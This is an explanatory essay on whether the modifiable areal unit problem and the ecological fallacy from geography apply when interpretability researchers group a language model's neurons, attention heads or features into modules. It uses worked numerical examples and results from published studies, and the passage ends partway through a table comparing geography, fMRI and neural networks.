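# Does the modifiable areal unit problem apply to neurons grouped into modules?

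## What do neurons, modules and internal correlations mean here?

Geographers have known about the modifiable areal unit problem since the 1930s. The correlation between two properties of districts, such as average income and election turnout, can grow, shrink or change sign when the district boundaries are redrawn, even though nothing about the people has changed.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how a neural network computes its outputs, now do something much like drawing districts. A language model contains at least tens of thousands of small computing elements, and usually far more. Researchers often group these elements, give each group a single number, and correlate the numbers. The question is whether a correlation between two groups can come from how researchers drew them rather than from anything the groups do.

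### Neurons, heads and the residual stream

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers, hundreds long in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes an update and adds it to the vector. At any depth, the vector is therefore the original plus all the updates so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named this running sum the residual stream. The stream is a channel that all the layers share, and it does no processing itself.

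A layer has two parts. The attention part consists of heads, each of which moves information between tokens. At the word "it", for instance, a head might bring over information from the noun that "it" stands for. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer run independently and that their outputs are added together, so it is reasonable to treat each head as a separate component.

The other part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately and contains the neurons. A neuron multiplies every entry of the incoming vector by a learned weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and passes the total through a fixed curve that flattens most negative values to near zero. The result is the neuron's activation at that token. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it as σ(w·x + b), where x is the incoming vector, w the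 weights, b the constant and σ the curve. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed vector by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream.

Some neurons are easy to describe. Gurnee and colleagues found one that activates almost exactly when the previous token contains a comma. Others track little more than a token's position in the text, which many neurons could track at once.

### Correlating the columns of a table

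Running a model over a text and recording every activation produces a table with one row per token and one column per neuron. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) defines the representation at a layer as such a table, with inputs as rows. The order of the columns carries no information because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary.

To find out whether two neurons behave alike, compare their columns. The Pearson correlation between columns x and y is

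r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √( Σ (xₜ − x̄)² × Σ (yₜ − ȳ)² )

where t runs over the tokens and x̄ and ȳ are the column averages. It is 1 when the two activations rise and fall in exact proportion, −1 when one falls exactly as the other rises, and 0 when there is no straight-line relation between them. Doubling every value in a column leaves r alone. That was the reason for choosing it in *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early study of which neurons in image-recognition networks resemble which. The researchers also tried mutual information, a measure that picks up curved relations too, and got similar results.

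A high r means that two activations went up and down together over one text. It doesn't mean that either neuron affects the other, and a different text could give a different r.

The same formula works for neurons in two different models, as long as both models process the same text. Gurnee and colleagues used it on five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, over 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one copy, they found the highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other copies, then subtracted the highest correlation found in a randomly rotated version of the layer. Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons scored above 0.5 after this subtraction. The follow-up *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) applies the measure at successive stages of training, on 5 million tokens. So researchers routinely correlate neurons and consider how much correlation would turn up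 anyway.

### Replacing a block of columns with one number

A unit is the smallest thing an analysis measures, such as a neuron, and a module is a set of units the analyst treats as one. Each module gets a single column, its module signal, which is usually the average of its units' columns. An invented example illustrates the effect this grouping can have. It has four tokens and two modules, A and B, with two neurons each.

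| Token | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Mean of A | Mean of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Each neuron in A has a correlation of 0.2 with each neuron in B. The unit-level correlation is the mean over all these pairs, so it is also 0.2. The module-level correlation is the correlation between the two averaged columns, which is exactly 1.

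Each neuron's column has a large part of its own and a small part common to all four neurons, a slight rise on tokens 1 and 2. Averaging within a module cancels the large parts, because A1 is high where A2 is low, and leaves only the small part. The two neurons in A correlate at −0.6, as do the two in B. A module's within-module consistency is the mean correlation between its units, and a module with a low value is heterogeneous. The large parts won't cancel this neatly in real modules, but the gap between the two levels does depend on how strongly the units inside each module correlate.

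The surviving part may or may not mean anything. Perhaps tokens 1 and 2 are French, and both modules help to process French. Or perhaps these tokens just come first in the text, where all four neurons are slightly more active. In both cases there is a shared component, a part of the signal common to most of the units, and the module-level correlation is 1.

A module's signal can also be something other than an average. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, borrow methods from brain research and treat attention heads as the nodes of a network. Each head's signal is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream at each token, so two heads that add opposite vectors of equal length get identical signals. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, study experts, which are blocks of neurons that the model uses only for some tokens. They point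 out that the sum of the activations inside an expert does not reflect what the expert outputs. So even after setting a module's boundaries, an analyst still has to choose how to compute its signal, and that choice could change the correlation.

### Why a module may be a mixed bag

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction that overlaps a little with the others. This works as long as only a few concepts are present at any one token. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which set out the idea using small artificial networks, reports that neurons that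 respond to one concept often sit in the same layer as polysemantic ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) still classes superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, and cites work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. Whatever the cause, if one neuron mixes cities with date formats, a module of a hundred neurons may well mix many more concepts.

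Researchers disagree about how heterogeneous modules are. Herbst and colleagues argue that in an ordinary model, where every neuron is available for every token, any group of neurons is probably doing thousands of unrelated computations at once. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts and found that neurons inside experts were consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and that the difference was larger in models that switch on a smaller share of their experts per token. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about a hundred ordinary MLP neurons were enough to control whether a model makes its verbs agree with their subjects. It seems safest to measure each module's heterogeneity.

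Another response is to use features instead of neurons as the units. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at each token. Each direction is a feature. Like a neuron, a feature has an activation at every token, so it gets a column in the table. Many features are easier to describe than neurons. In *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, Deng and Jin use a method closely related to the sparse autoencoder to take 16,384 features per layer from two small versions of Google's Gemma 3. They then build networks from the features' joint activity over a million tokens.

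Features also have problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When the dictionary's reconstructions replaced the real activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model with a tenth of its pretraining compute.

### Who draws the boundaries, and why

The simplest reason to group neurons is that they have too many pairwise correlations for a person to look through. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) counts 239,616 MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B, a small model, but only 234 larger components. That makes about 28.7 billion pairs of neurons and 27,261 pairs of components.

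Averaging also reduces variation specific to single units, which people tend to call noise. That word is a bit misleading here, because a network's activations can be read exactly, whereas a brain scanner adds measurement error. In a network, averaging reduces variation that this analyst doesn't care about but another might.

Sharkey and colleagues suggest that if single neurons aren't a model's real working parts, groups or patterns of neurons may be. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, they found six neurons in six different layers that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Removing all six substantially changes most of the predictions, but removing any one does almost nothing, so testing neurons one at a time would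 have missed their joint effect. The six layers contain 86,016 MLP neurons, yet the model's predictions after "an" mostly stay the same when only these six are kept, along with four others that matter for a large share of all prompts.

Units can be grouped according to the model's architecture. Li and colleagues use the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B as their groups, Herbst and colleagues use experts, and whole layers are another option. The analyst then doesn't have to draw any boundaries, but the components engineers designed may not match how the trained network divides its work. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that they match, because heads can also be polysemantic and some representations seem to span several layers.

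An analyst can also group by judgement. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) map the features active on a single prompt and merge related ones into "supernodes". One of their prompts calls for the acronym of a made-up National Digital Analytics Group. They merge three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts, because only the initial D matters for the acronym. That grouping suits this prompt but might make no sense on another. They acknowledge that the groupings can be loose. For example, their supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that activates more strongly on the word "synergy" than on the player's name. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method covered all the groupings they needed. In *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs*, a language model makes these judgements instead of a person, using written descriptions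 of the features.

The remaining option is to derive the grouping from data, which is how Shilov and colleagues arrived at their six neurons. They scored how much each neuron influenced the model's next-token prediction on ten million prompts and kept the top five per layer for each prompt. They then linked neurons that were kept for the same prompt more often than would be expected from their separate frequencies, and ran a clustering algorithm on the links.

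A module is predefined if somebody fixes it before looking at the correlations, and data-drawn if it is derived from them. Heads, layers and experts are clearly predefined. Supernodes are harder to classify, because Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features that are active in similar contexts, which is close to grouping by correlation. A strong correlation among a module's units is a finding if the module is predefined, but the units of a data-drawn module were grouped because they correlate, so the evidence for that module has to come from somewhere else. Shilov and colleagues get this evidence by removing neurons and checking what happens to the predictions on a further ten million prompts not used in the search.

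## What happens to a correlation when geographers redraw their boundaries?

Geographers ran into the modifiable areal unit problem even with predefined units such as census tracts, counties and states. An analyst who uses these units can't have picked the boundaries to suit a result, but the officials who drew them could have put them somewhere else.

The problem has two parts. The scale effect is the change in a result when the same people are grouped into fewer, larger areas. The zoning effect is the change when the number of areas stays the same but their boundaries move. In *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, Wong gives a mild example of the scale effect from Washington, D.C., which had 433 census block groups nested inside 188 tracts in 2000. The number of white residents and the number of elderly residents correlate at 0.28 across the block groups and 0.32 across the tracts.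 For the zoning effect, Wong points to the Census Bureau's nine divisions of the United States and the Environmental Protection Agency's ten regions, which split the country at nearly the same scale but along different lines. The two effects are hard to separate in practice because, as Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025) note in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, making areas larger also moves their borders.

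### Merging tracts and counties

Gehlke and Biehl described the scale effect in 1934. They correlated juvenile delinquency with monthly rents across census tracts, then merged the tracts into fewer and larger areas, recomputing the correlation at each step. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics*, a thesis chapter that revisits these results, gives the figures for two series. In one, the correlation strengthened steadily from −0.502 to −0.763. In the other, it started at −0.563, weakened for a while and then ended at −0.621. Larger areas tended to give stronger correlations, but not at every step. Gehlke and Biehl also grouped the results of coin tosses, and those correlations changed too, which shows that grouping can change a correlation without any social process behind it.

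Openshaw and Taylor named the problem in 1979, in *A Million or so Correlation Coefficients*. Across the 99 counties of Iowa, they found a correlation of 0.3466 between the Republican share of the 1968 vote and the share of residents over 65. They then used a computer to merge the counties into fewer areas in thousands of different ways. For many choices of the number of areas, they put the possible range of the correlation at −0.999 to 0.999. Even with 72 areas, which leaves at least 45 counties unmerged, they found correlations from −0.579 to 0.927.

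An open-source reproduction from April 2026 correlated presidential votes with residents over 60. Its county-level correlation was 0.22, which differs from the original study's, probably because the data differed. For each number of areas, it drew 1,000 random sets of contiguous areas, in which every county touches another county of the same area, and 1,000 random sets of groups without that restriction.

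| Number of areas | Contiguous areas: mean r (range) | Unrestricted groups: mean r (range) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.590 (−0.363 to 0.990) | 0.670 (−0.594 to 0.985) |
| 24 | 0.349 (−0.015 to 0.732) | 0.516 (0.032 to 0.842) |
| 48 | 0.285 (0.044 to 0.501) | 0.355 (0.068 to 0.601) |
| 72 | 0.245 (0.103 to 0.409) | 0.276 (0.077 to 0.466) |
| 98 | 0.221 (0.183 to 0.253) | 0.222 (0.184 to 0.263) |

Each column shows the scale effect from top to bottom, and the range inside each cell shows the zoning effect. At 72 areas the range is much narrower than the one Openshaw and Taylor reported. This is partly because the data are different, but they were also trying to find the full range of possible correlations, and the most extreme ones seem to be rare. An analyst who happens to use one boundary system is unlikely to get −0.579, though one who searches for that result might.

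Part of the zoning effect at coarse scales is ordinary small-sample scatter and has nothing to do with geography. A correlation calculated from only six areas is very unstable. By the usual approximation, 95% of random samples of six from a population with a correlation of 0.35 would produce values between about −0.64 and 0.91, which is close to the range in the table.

The problem persists even with standard boundaries and many areas. Flowerdew (2011) correlated 18 variables from the 2001 census of England at the three scales at which the government publishes the data. The correlations differed significantly between scales in around 60% of cases, which is often enough to worry about, but many correlations stayed more or less the same.

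### From areas to individual people

All of these comparisons are between sets of areas. *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (Robinson, 1950) compared areas with people, using 1930 US census data on 97 million people aged ten and over. About 16% of black Americans were illiterate, compared with just under 3% of white Americans. About 10% of immigrants were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country. Robinson computed the correlations of illiteracy with race and with immigrant status at three levels: across individuals, across the 48 states, and across the Census Bureau's nine divisions.

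| | Individuals | States | Divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

The first row shows a weak correlation becoming a nearly perfect one. In the second row, the correlation changes sign. Immigrants were more likely to be illiterate than other people, yet states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The most likely explanation is that immigrants mostly settled in states where nearly all native-born people could read.

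Robinson's explanation starts from the fact that a correlation across individuals depends on how many people have both traits, while a correlation across areas uses only each area's total for each trait. New England, for example, had 76,000 black residents and 244,000 illiterate ones in a population of 6.7 million. The census counted 4,000 people who were both, but any number from zero to 76,000 would have been consistent with exactly the same state and division percentages.

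The mathematics splits the covariance, which is the top half of the correlation formula divided by the number of cases, into two parts:

total covariance = Σ (nₐ/N)(x̄ₐ − x̄)(ȳₐ − ȳ) + Σ (nₐ/N) Covₐ(x, y)

Here a runs over the areas, nₐ is the number of people in area a, N is the total population, x̄ₐ and ȳₐ are the area's averages, x̄ and ȳ are the overall averages, and Covₐ is the covariance among the people inside area a. The first sum is the between-area part, which is large when areas with a high average x also have a high average y. The second sum is the within-area part, which averaging removes.

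Dividing everything by the standard deviations turns this into a statement about correlations:

r = ηₓ η_y r_b + √(1 − ηₓ²) √(1 − η_y²) r_w

where r is the correlation across individuals, r_b the correlation across areas (with each area weighted by its population) and r_w the average correlation inside areas. The quantity ηₓ² is the share of the variance in x that lies between areas, and η_y² is the same for y. Robinson gives the equation rearranged to put r_b on the left.

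A made-up example shows how 0.203 and 0.946 can both be right. Suppose 10% of the variance in race and 2% of the variance in illiteracy lie between divisions. Then ηₓη_y is √(0.10 × 0.02), or about 0.045, and the between-area part contributes only 0.045 × 0.946 ≈ 0.04 to the individual correlation. The other 0.16 comes from differences between people who live in the same division. The nine division averages are almost perfectly correlated, but they account for only a small part of how people differ. The correlation of 0.946 doesn't reflect this because it is the between-area covariance divided by the spread of the area averages, which is equally small.

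The sign can flip for the same reason. With immigration, a positive within-area part outweighed a small, negative between-area part. Comparing only the areas leaves out the positive part, so the correlation appears negative.

Robinson also offered an explanation for the scale effect. When small areas merge, they become more mixed, so more of the correlation lies within them, which lowers the area-level correlation. But the share of variance between areas also falls, which raises the area-level correlation. Robinson judged that the second effect is usually larger.

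Later simulations suggest this is too simple. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* starts from artificial variables on a map of 400 regions and merges the regions at random 1,000 times. In one test, both variables were clustered to the same degree and correlated at 0.4. After merging down to 40 areas, the average correlation was 0.38 when neighbouring regions tended to be alike and 0.39 when they tended to differ. The covariance fell by 59% in the first case and 97% in the second, but the correlation barely changed because each variable's variance also shrank. When the two variables were clustered to different degrees, a correlation of 0.4 usually rose. According to the chapter, predicting the original correlation from the merged one would be very difficult, if possible at all.

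### Two different mistakes

Robinson warned about the ecological fallacy, which is inferring a relation between individuals from a relation between groups. This fallacy and the modifiable areal unit problem can each occur without the other, though people often confuse them.

Someone who concludes from the state figures that immigrants read better than the native-born has committed the ecological fallacy, and would be wrong even if state lines could never move. Openshaw and Taylor's Iowa correlations, by contrast, change with the boundaries, even for a researcher who cares only about areas and not about whether old people vote Republican. *Bats, bugs, and babies*, a critique of a study that used county data on infant mortality, illustrates the ecological fallacy alone with a made-up example of sixteen individuals in four groups of four. The group averages of two variables correlate at 0.998,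 while the individual values correlate at −0.072. Within every group, people with higher values of one variable tend to have lower values of the other.

The areal unit problem is related to the ecological fallacy, since a researcher who uses area data to study individuals will get a different wrong answer from each set of boundaries. Wong counts the areal unit problem as one of the sources of the fallacy. According to Lee and colleagues, a researcher facing the ecological fallacy knows which level matters but lacks the data for it, while one facing the areal unit problem may have all the data and still not know which areas to use.

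### Why it matters that neighbours are alike

Wong points out that merging the small areas inside a larger one would change nothing if they all had identical values. Real neighbouring areas are similar but not identical. They are similar because people with similar incomes end up on the same streets, and people who share a school or an employer become more alike over time.

Holt, Steel and colleagues (1996), in *Aggregation and ecological effects in geographically based data*, built statistical models of populations made up of groups like these. They showed that small effects that are easy to overlook in individual data can grow substantially in area averages, and illustrated the size of the difference with the 1991 UK census.

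A standard calculation, simpler than their models, gives a feel for how this happens. Take areas of n people each. Let r be the ordinary correlation between x and y across individuals. Let δₓ be the correlation between the x values of two different people in the same area, δ_y the same for y, and δₓᵧ the correlation between one person's x and another person's y. Then

area-level correlation = [r + (n − 1)δₓᵧ] / √( [1 + (n − 1)δₓ] × [1 + (n − 1)δ_y] )

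The δ terms measure how alike neighbours are, and each is multiplied by n − 1. Suppose r is 0.1, δₓ and δ_y are both 0.05, and δₓᵧ is 0.04. Resemblances this faint wouldn't be noticeable in a few pairs of neighbours. But with 500 people per area, the area-level correlation is 0.77, because the resemblance adds up over many pairs of people while individual differences average out.

Random grouping makes all the δ terms roughly zero, because the people in each area have nothing in common beyond belonging to the same population. The formula then gives r, so random grouping doesn't change the expected correlation, however large the areas are. It does leave fewer data points, so the correlation from any single grouping can be further from r.

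Flowerdew and Green (1994) merged cells in simulated grids in three ways to see how the correlation between two variables changed. Merging cells at random did not change the correlation but increased its standard error. Merging cells with similar values of one variable raised the correlation but did not change the regression slope (the average change in one variable for each unit of the other). Merging neighbouring cells changed both the correlation and the slope.

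Random grouping tends to leave a correlation near its original value only if no small set of members dominates the groups' averages. In the 2026 Iowa reproduction, unrestricted random grouping into six groups gave an average correlation of 0.67, three times the county-level figure, probably because of weighting. The reproduction added up people and votes before computing each group's percentages, so the county around Des Moines strongly influences the percentages of any group that includes it, and a few populous counties largely determine the correlation. Openshaw and Taylor gave every county equal weight, and their correlations clustered at or near the original value.

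How alike neighbours are on each variable doesn't fully explain the severity of the problem either. Fotheringham and Wong (1991) looked for a link between clustering and severity in US census data and found very little. Merging areas affected the share of black residents and the share of homeowners in much the same way, although the two were clustered quite differently. The δₓᵧ term may explain some of this. Two variables can each be strongly clustered without one person's x predicting a neighbour's y, and then the numerator of the formula stays small while the denominator grows.

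### Is it really a problem with the areas?

Some statisticians think geographers blame the boundaries for a fault in the analysis. Holt, Steel and Tranmer argue in *Area homogeneity and the Modifiable Areal Unit Problem* that the problem arises because the statistical model leaves out area effects, the influences that make people in one place resemble each other. Including these effects, they say, explains why results change when the boundaries do.

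On this view, an analyst who knows which characteristics set the areas apart can use them to adjust the area-level results. Holt, Steel and their colleagues proposed a way to do this in 1996, and Steel, Tranmer and Holt give one for linear regression in *Unravelling Ecological Analysis*. The 1996 aim was to remove the bias "or at least reduce" it, which seems realistic, since the adjustment can only deal with differences that somebody has thought of and measured. Wong, writing in 2004, found that no general solution existed.

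Wong also reports a more relaxed view, that results at different scales should differ because different processes operate at each scale. For example, the correlation between wealth and voting among people need not match the correlation among states, and neither is a mistake. This seems right, but it explains the scale effect better than the zoning effect, because it is hard to name a process that operates in one random set of six Iowa areas and not in another.

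Robinson's paper also led many researchers to believe that individual data are closer to the truth. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables* describes how epidemiology textbooks and courses have repeated Robinson's warning ever since. A decent argument for this view is that asbestos in a neighbourhood can only make someone ill if that person came into contact with it.

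Individual data can also mislead. The individualistic fallacy is the mistake of explaining what happens to people only by their own characteristics and ignoring the groups they belong to. If a state spends almost nothing on schools, more of its residents will be illiterate, whatever their race, but a single correlation across all individuals in the country would not show this.

In *Response*, Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009) defended a reanalysis of Robinson's data that made this point. The reanalysis used a multilevel model, which estimates differences between individuals and between groups at the same time. They concluded that the individual correlations Robinson preferred were not enough to explain who was illiterate. "You have to think about the individual and the context," their co-author Nancy Krieger told Harvard Medical School. The state-level correlation of −0.526 is still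 misleading about individuals, since immigrants were not less likely to be illiterate. But the reanalysis undermines the idea that analyzing the smallest unit is enough.

### How often it affects published research

Lee and colleagues tried to find out how much the problem distorts results in political science. They first simulated a 100-by-100 grid of cells with random values for three variables. They merged the cells into square blocks of 4 to 100 cells, then shifted the blocks one cell east or south and ran the same regressions again.

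Most results were unremarkable when all the values were equally likely. When some values were more likely than others, one variable had a significant negative relationship with the outcome across single cells but a significant positive one in most of the merged grids. Lee and colleagues also compared pairs of grids with the same block size but different borders. For that variable, only one of the two grids gave a significant result in 8 of 80 pairs when the values were equally likely, and in 28 of 80 when they weren't. No pair gave two significant results with opposite signs.

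They found similar trouble in real data. Within most US states, densely populated places voted more Democratic in 2020, but the strength of the correlation varied a lot between counties, towns, school districts and legislative districts. Across congressional districts it ranged from nearly −1 in Idaho to nearly 1 in Minnesota and Louisiana. (Idaho has only two congressional districts, and two points always give a correlation of 1 or −1, so that case shouldn't count for much.)

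Their reanalysis of Colantone and Stanig's 2018 study of the Brexit referendum is more telling. The original study explained support for Brexit partly by competition from imports, using a standard set of small European statistical regions. Lee and colleagues switched to the next larger set, which other researchers on the topic commonly use. In some models, the link with imports was no longer significant, and areas with more immigrant arrivals were significantly less likely to support Brexit.

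To see how many studies might be at risk, Lee and colleagues reviewed papers published in two leading journals from 2016 to 2020. In the *American Political Science Review*, 124 of 221 empirical papers used some kind of area, and they could name a plausible alternative for 53 of those. In the *American Journal of Political Science*, 114 of 251 papers used areas, and 59 of those had a plausible alternative. The results of these 112 papers might have been different with other areas, but Lee and colleagues reanalysed only two studies, so the counts don't show that they would have been. Only 14 papers in the two journals included a check of their results on a second set of areas.

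Checking is useful, but Lee and colleagues think a single check proves little when dozens of other boundary systems would have been just as reasonable. They would rather researchers justify their choice of areas in advance. For example, some studies of drug violence in Mexico propose that violence falls when a town's mayor belongs to the same party as the state governor. Mayors govern municipalities, so the municipality is the right area and results for other areas are irrelevant. Another study links violence to income inequality without explaining how one leads to the other. Inequality can be measured in any area with more than one household, so that theory is no reason to choose municipalities over other areas.

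Smaller areas aren't always safer either. If a cause acts on whole municipalities, splitting each one into ten pieces creates ten data points that all received the same treatment, and a researcher who treats them as independent is more likely to find an effect that isn't there. Some political scientists use square grid cells because the cells have nothing to do with politics. Lee and colleagues consider this a weakness, because a researcher with no reason to choose one grid also has no reason to dismiss other grids that produce a different result.

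## Is grouping neurons the same operation as grouping census tracts?

Gehlke and Biehl grouped census tracts and correlated two variables across the groups. Correlating two modules over a text is a different operation, because the correlation is taken across positions in the text. But interpretability researchers sometimes perform the geographers' operation too, correlating two properties across groups of attention heads. The correlation can then depend on how the heads are grouped, as it did for the counties of Iowa. The two operations are easy to confuse because both usually start with an average.

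### Merging rows and merging columns

A census table has one row per tract and one column per property, such as rent or delinquency. Merging tracts reduces the number of rows but keeps the same columns, so the analyst has fewer places over which to correlate the properties. *S-maup* (Duque, Laniado and Polo, 2018) lists experiments on the areal unit problem going back to 1934. In all of them, researchers merged people or small areas into larger areas, most often by taking the mean.

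Replacing a block of neurons with a module signal makes an activation table narrower and leaves every row, one per token, in place. When Li and colleagues correlated the heads of Llama-3.1-8B, they used 24 sequences of 2,048 tokens, which is 49,152 rows. If they had averaged the 1,024 heads into 32 layers, each correlation would still have rested on 49,152 rows. So a correlation between modules escapes the small-sample scatter that made results from six Iowa areas so unstable. (Nearby tokens in a text resemble each other, so the rows are worth less than their number suggests, but grouping neurons doesn't make that worse.)

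The correlations also measure different things. In Iowa, the Republican vote share and the share of older residents exist before anyone draws a boundary, and two sets of areas give different correlations between the same two variables. A module signal doesn't exist until someone decides which neurons belong to the module, and moving a neuron from module A to module B changes both variables. Two groupings can therefore give different correlations that are both correct. If a researcher labels one module "the grammar module", readers may wrongly assume that the label means the same thing under any grouping.

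Robinson's split of a covariance into between-area and within-area parts works by sorting rows into groups, so it doesn't apply to merged columns either.

The modifiable areal unit problem does apply if the analyst treats neurons as the cases and inputs as the variables. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) put neurons in the rows of a table and inputs in the columns, then measure how similar two inputs are by comparing their columns. A researcher who averaged the neurons into modules before correlating two inputs would be performing the same operation as a geographer who groups cases into tracts before correlating two variables.

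### Nine heads and three correlations

Researchers also treat heads as cases when they score each head on two properties and check whether the scores are correlated. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) does this with two measures of how a head helps a model learn from examples in its prompt, and Li and colleagues do something similar with pairs of heads. The modifiable areal unit problem applies unchanged to such correlations.

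An invented model with nine heads in three layers is enough to show it. Each cell gives a head's scores on properties X and Y, in that order.

| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Layer average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Layer 2 | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | 5, 5 |
| Layer 3 | 7, 9 | 8, 8 | 9, 7 | 8, 8 |
| Position average | 4, 6 | 5, 5 | 6, 4 | |

Across the nine heads, the correlation between X and Y is 0.8. Across the three layer averages, it is 1. If the heads are instead grouped by their position within the layer, with all the first heads together and so on, it is −1. The change from nine heads to three layers is a scale effect. The change from layers to positions is a zoning effect, since both groupings have three groups of three heads, and it moves the correlation from its maximum possible value to its minimum.

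Nobody would group heads by position in practice, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. But no renumbering gives a correlation other than −1. There are 36 ways to sort these heads into three groups with one head from each layer, and 34 of them give −1. In the other two, all the groups have the same averages, so the correlation is undefined.

The −1 and the +1 are both accurate, because Y falls as X rises inside every layer and both properties increase with depth. The layer averages show whether deeper layers have more of both properties, while comparing heads within a layer shows whether the two properties trade off there. The 0.8 mixes these two relationships. When both properties change with depth, a correlation across all heads may reflect little besides that shared change.

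### Averaging over tokens

Rows also disappear when a researcher averages activations over each prompt and then correlates neurons across prompts. Suppose the three layers in the same nine pairs of numbers are instead three prompts of three tokens each, and X and Y are the activations of two neurons. The neurons correlate at 0.8 across tokens, at 1 across prompt averages and at −1 across the averages for each token position. This could happen if both neurons respond to a prompt's topic, but one becomes more active as the prompt goes on and the other becomes less active.

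Unlike heads, tokens come in a meaningful order. A researcher can cut a text into sentences, paragraphs or windows of fixed length and then move the cuts, which closely resembles redrawing a boundary. Analysts of time series face the same problem when they merge days into weeks or months. A study that averages over the neurons in a module and then over the tokens in a prompt has merged both columns and rows, and either step could affect its result.

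### Phone calls and tweets in Belgium

Geographers also merge variables when they merge places in a network. A table of phone calls between places has one row and one column for each place, so merging two places merges two rows and two columns. The resulting network is more like a network of modules than Robinson's states are.

Gandica, Decuyper and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the effect of node aggregation on community detection*, tested whether the clusters in such networks persist when nodes are merged. They built one network from 291,552 tweets by 18,327 Twitter users in Belgium. Each user was placed at the average position of their tweets, and replies between users counted as links. The other network had 1,168 phone towers in and around Brussels, linked by 13 million calls. They merged the nodes into municipalities and, separately, into square cells from 125 metres to 32 kilometres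 wide, adding up the links each time. Then they ran a community-detection algorithm, which looks for clusters of nodes with many links inside them and few between them, and scored how well the new clusters matched the original ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical.

The Twitter clusters changed almost immediately as the cells grew. Their score was already down to about 0.7 with 125-metre cells, and it kept falling with larger ones. Some of the original clusters had members all over the country, and compact regional clusters replaced them. The phone clusters changed less, scoring higher than the Twitter clusters at every cell size and still scoring 0.64 at the level of whole municipalities.

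Gandica and colleagues offer only hypotheses about why the two networks differ. The most interesting is that a phone tower already combines many people. If so, the phone network may look robust partly because much of the merging happened before the analysis began.

They also propose an "aggregability index" to warn of trouble:

η = I(C; P) / H(C)

C is the set of clusters found among the original nodes, and P is the set of areas. H(C) is the uncertainty about which cluster a randomly chosen node belongs to, and I(C; P) is how much knowing the node's area reduces that uncertainty. Suppose eight neurons form two clusters of four, and an analyst groups them into four modules of two. If both neurons in every module come from the same cluster, η is 1. If every module contains one neuron from each cluster, η is 0 and the modules retain no information about the original clusters.

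An η of 1 guarantees that the clusters survive, provided the algorithm scores clusters only by the total weight of the links within and between them. Many popular algorithms do this, but not those that count paths through the network. A lower η gives only the best case for how well the clusters match, and in the Twitter data the match fell much faster than η did.

A change in the clusters isn't always an error. Gandica and colleagues point out that merging a social network by county shows which counties interact, while merging it by age shows which age groups interact. The two sets of clusters may be unrelated, and both may be worth knowing. Likewise, grouping a model's attention heads by layer and grouping them by function could produce two unrelated sets of clusters.

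Gandica and colleagues, though, added up the links between the members of two areas. The nearest equivalent for a network of correlated neurons is the unit-level correlation, which averages over all the pairs. Most networks of modules take the further step of correlating the two module signals, which can produce a link far stronger than any link between the members, as when 0.2 became 1 in the four-neuron example. The Belgian results show that clusters can change even without this extra step.

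### How the three fields compare

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a stand-in for neural activity, falls between geography and neural networks. The data form a table with one row per time point and one column per voxel, a small cube of brain. Researchers usually average the voxels in each region and correlate the regions over time, so they merge columns, as interpretability researchers do.

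| | Geography | fMRI | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What are the units? | People, households or small areas | Voxels | Neurons, heads or features |
| Can researchers observe them singly? | Small areas yes, people often not | Voxels yes, the neurons inside them no | Yes, at every token |
| Do neighbours resemble each other? | Usually | Yes, partly because of how scanning works | Neurons in a standard layer have no neighbours |
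| Can researchers intervene on them? | Rarely | Coarsely in people, more precisely in animals | Yes, on any of them |

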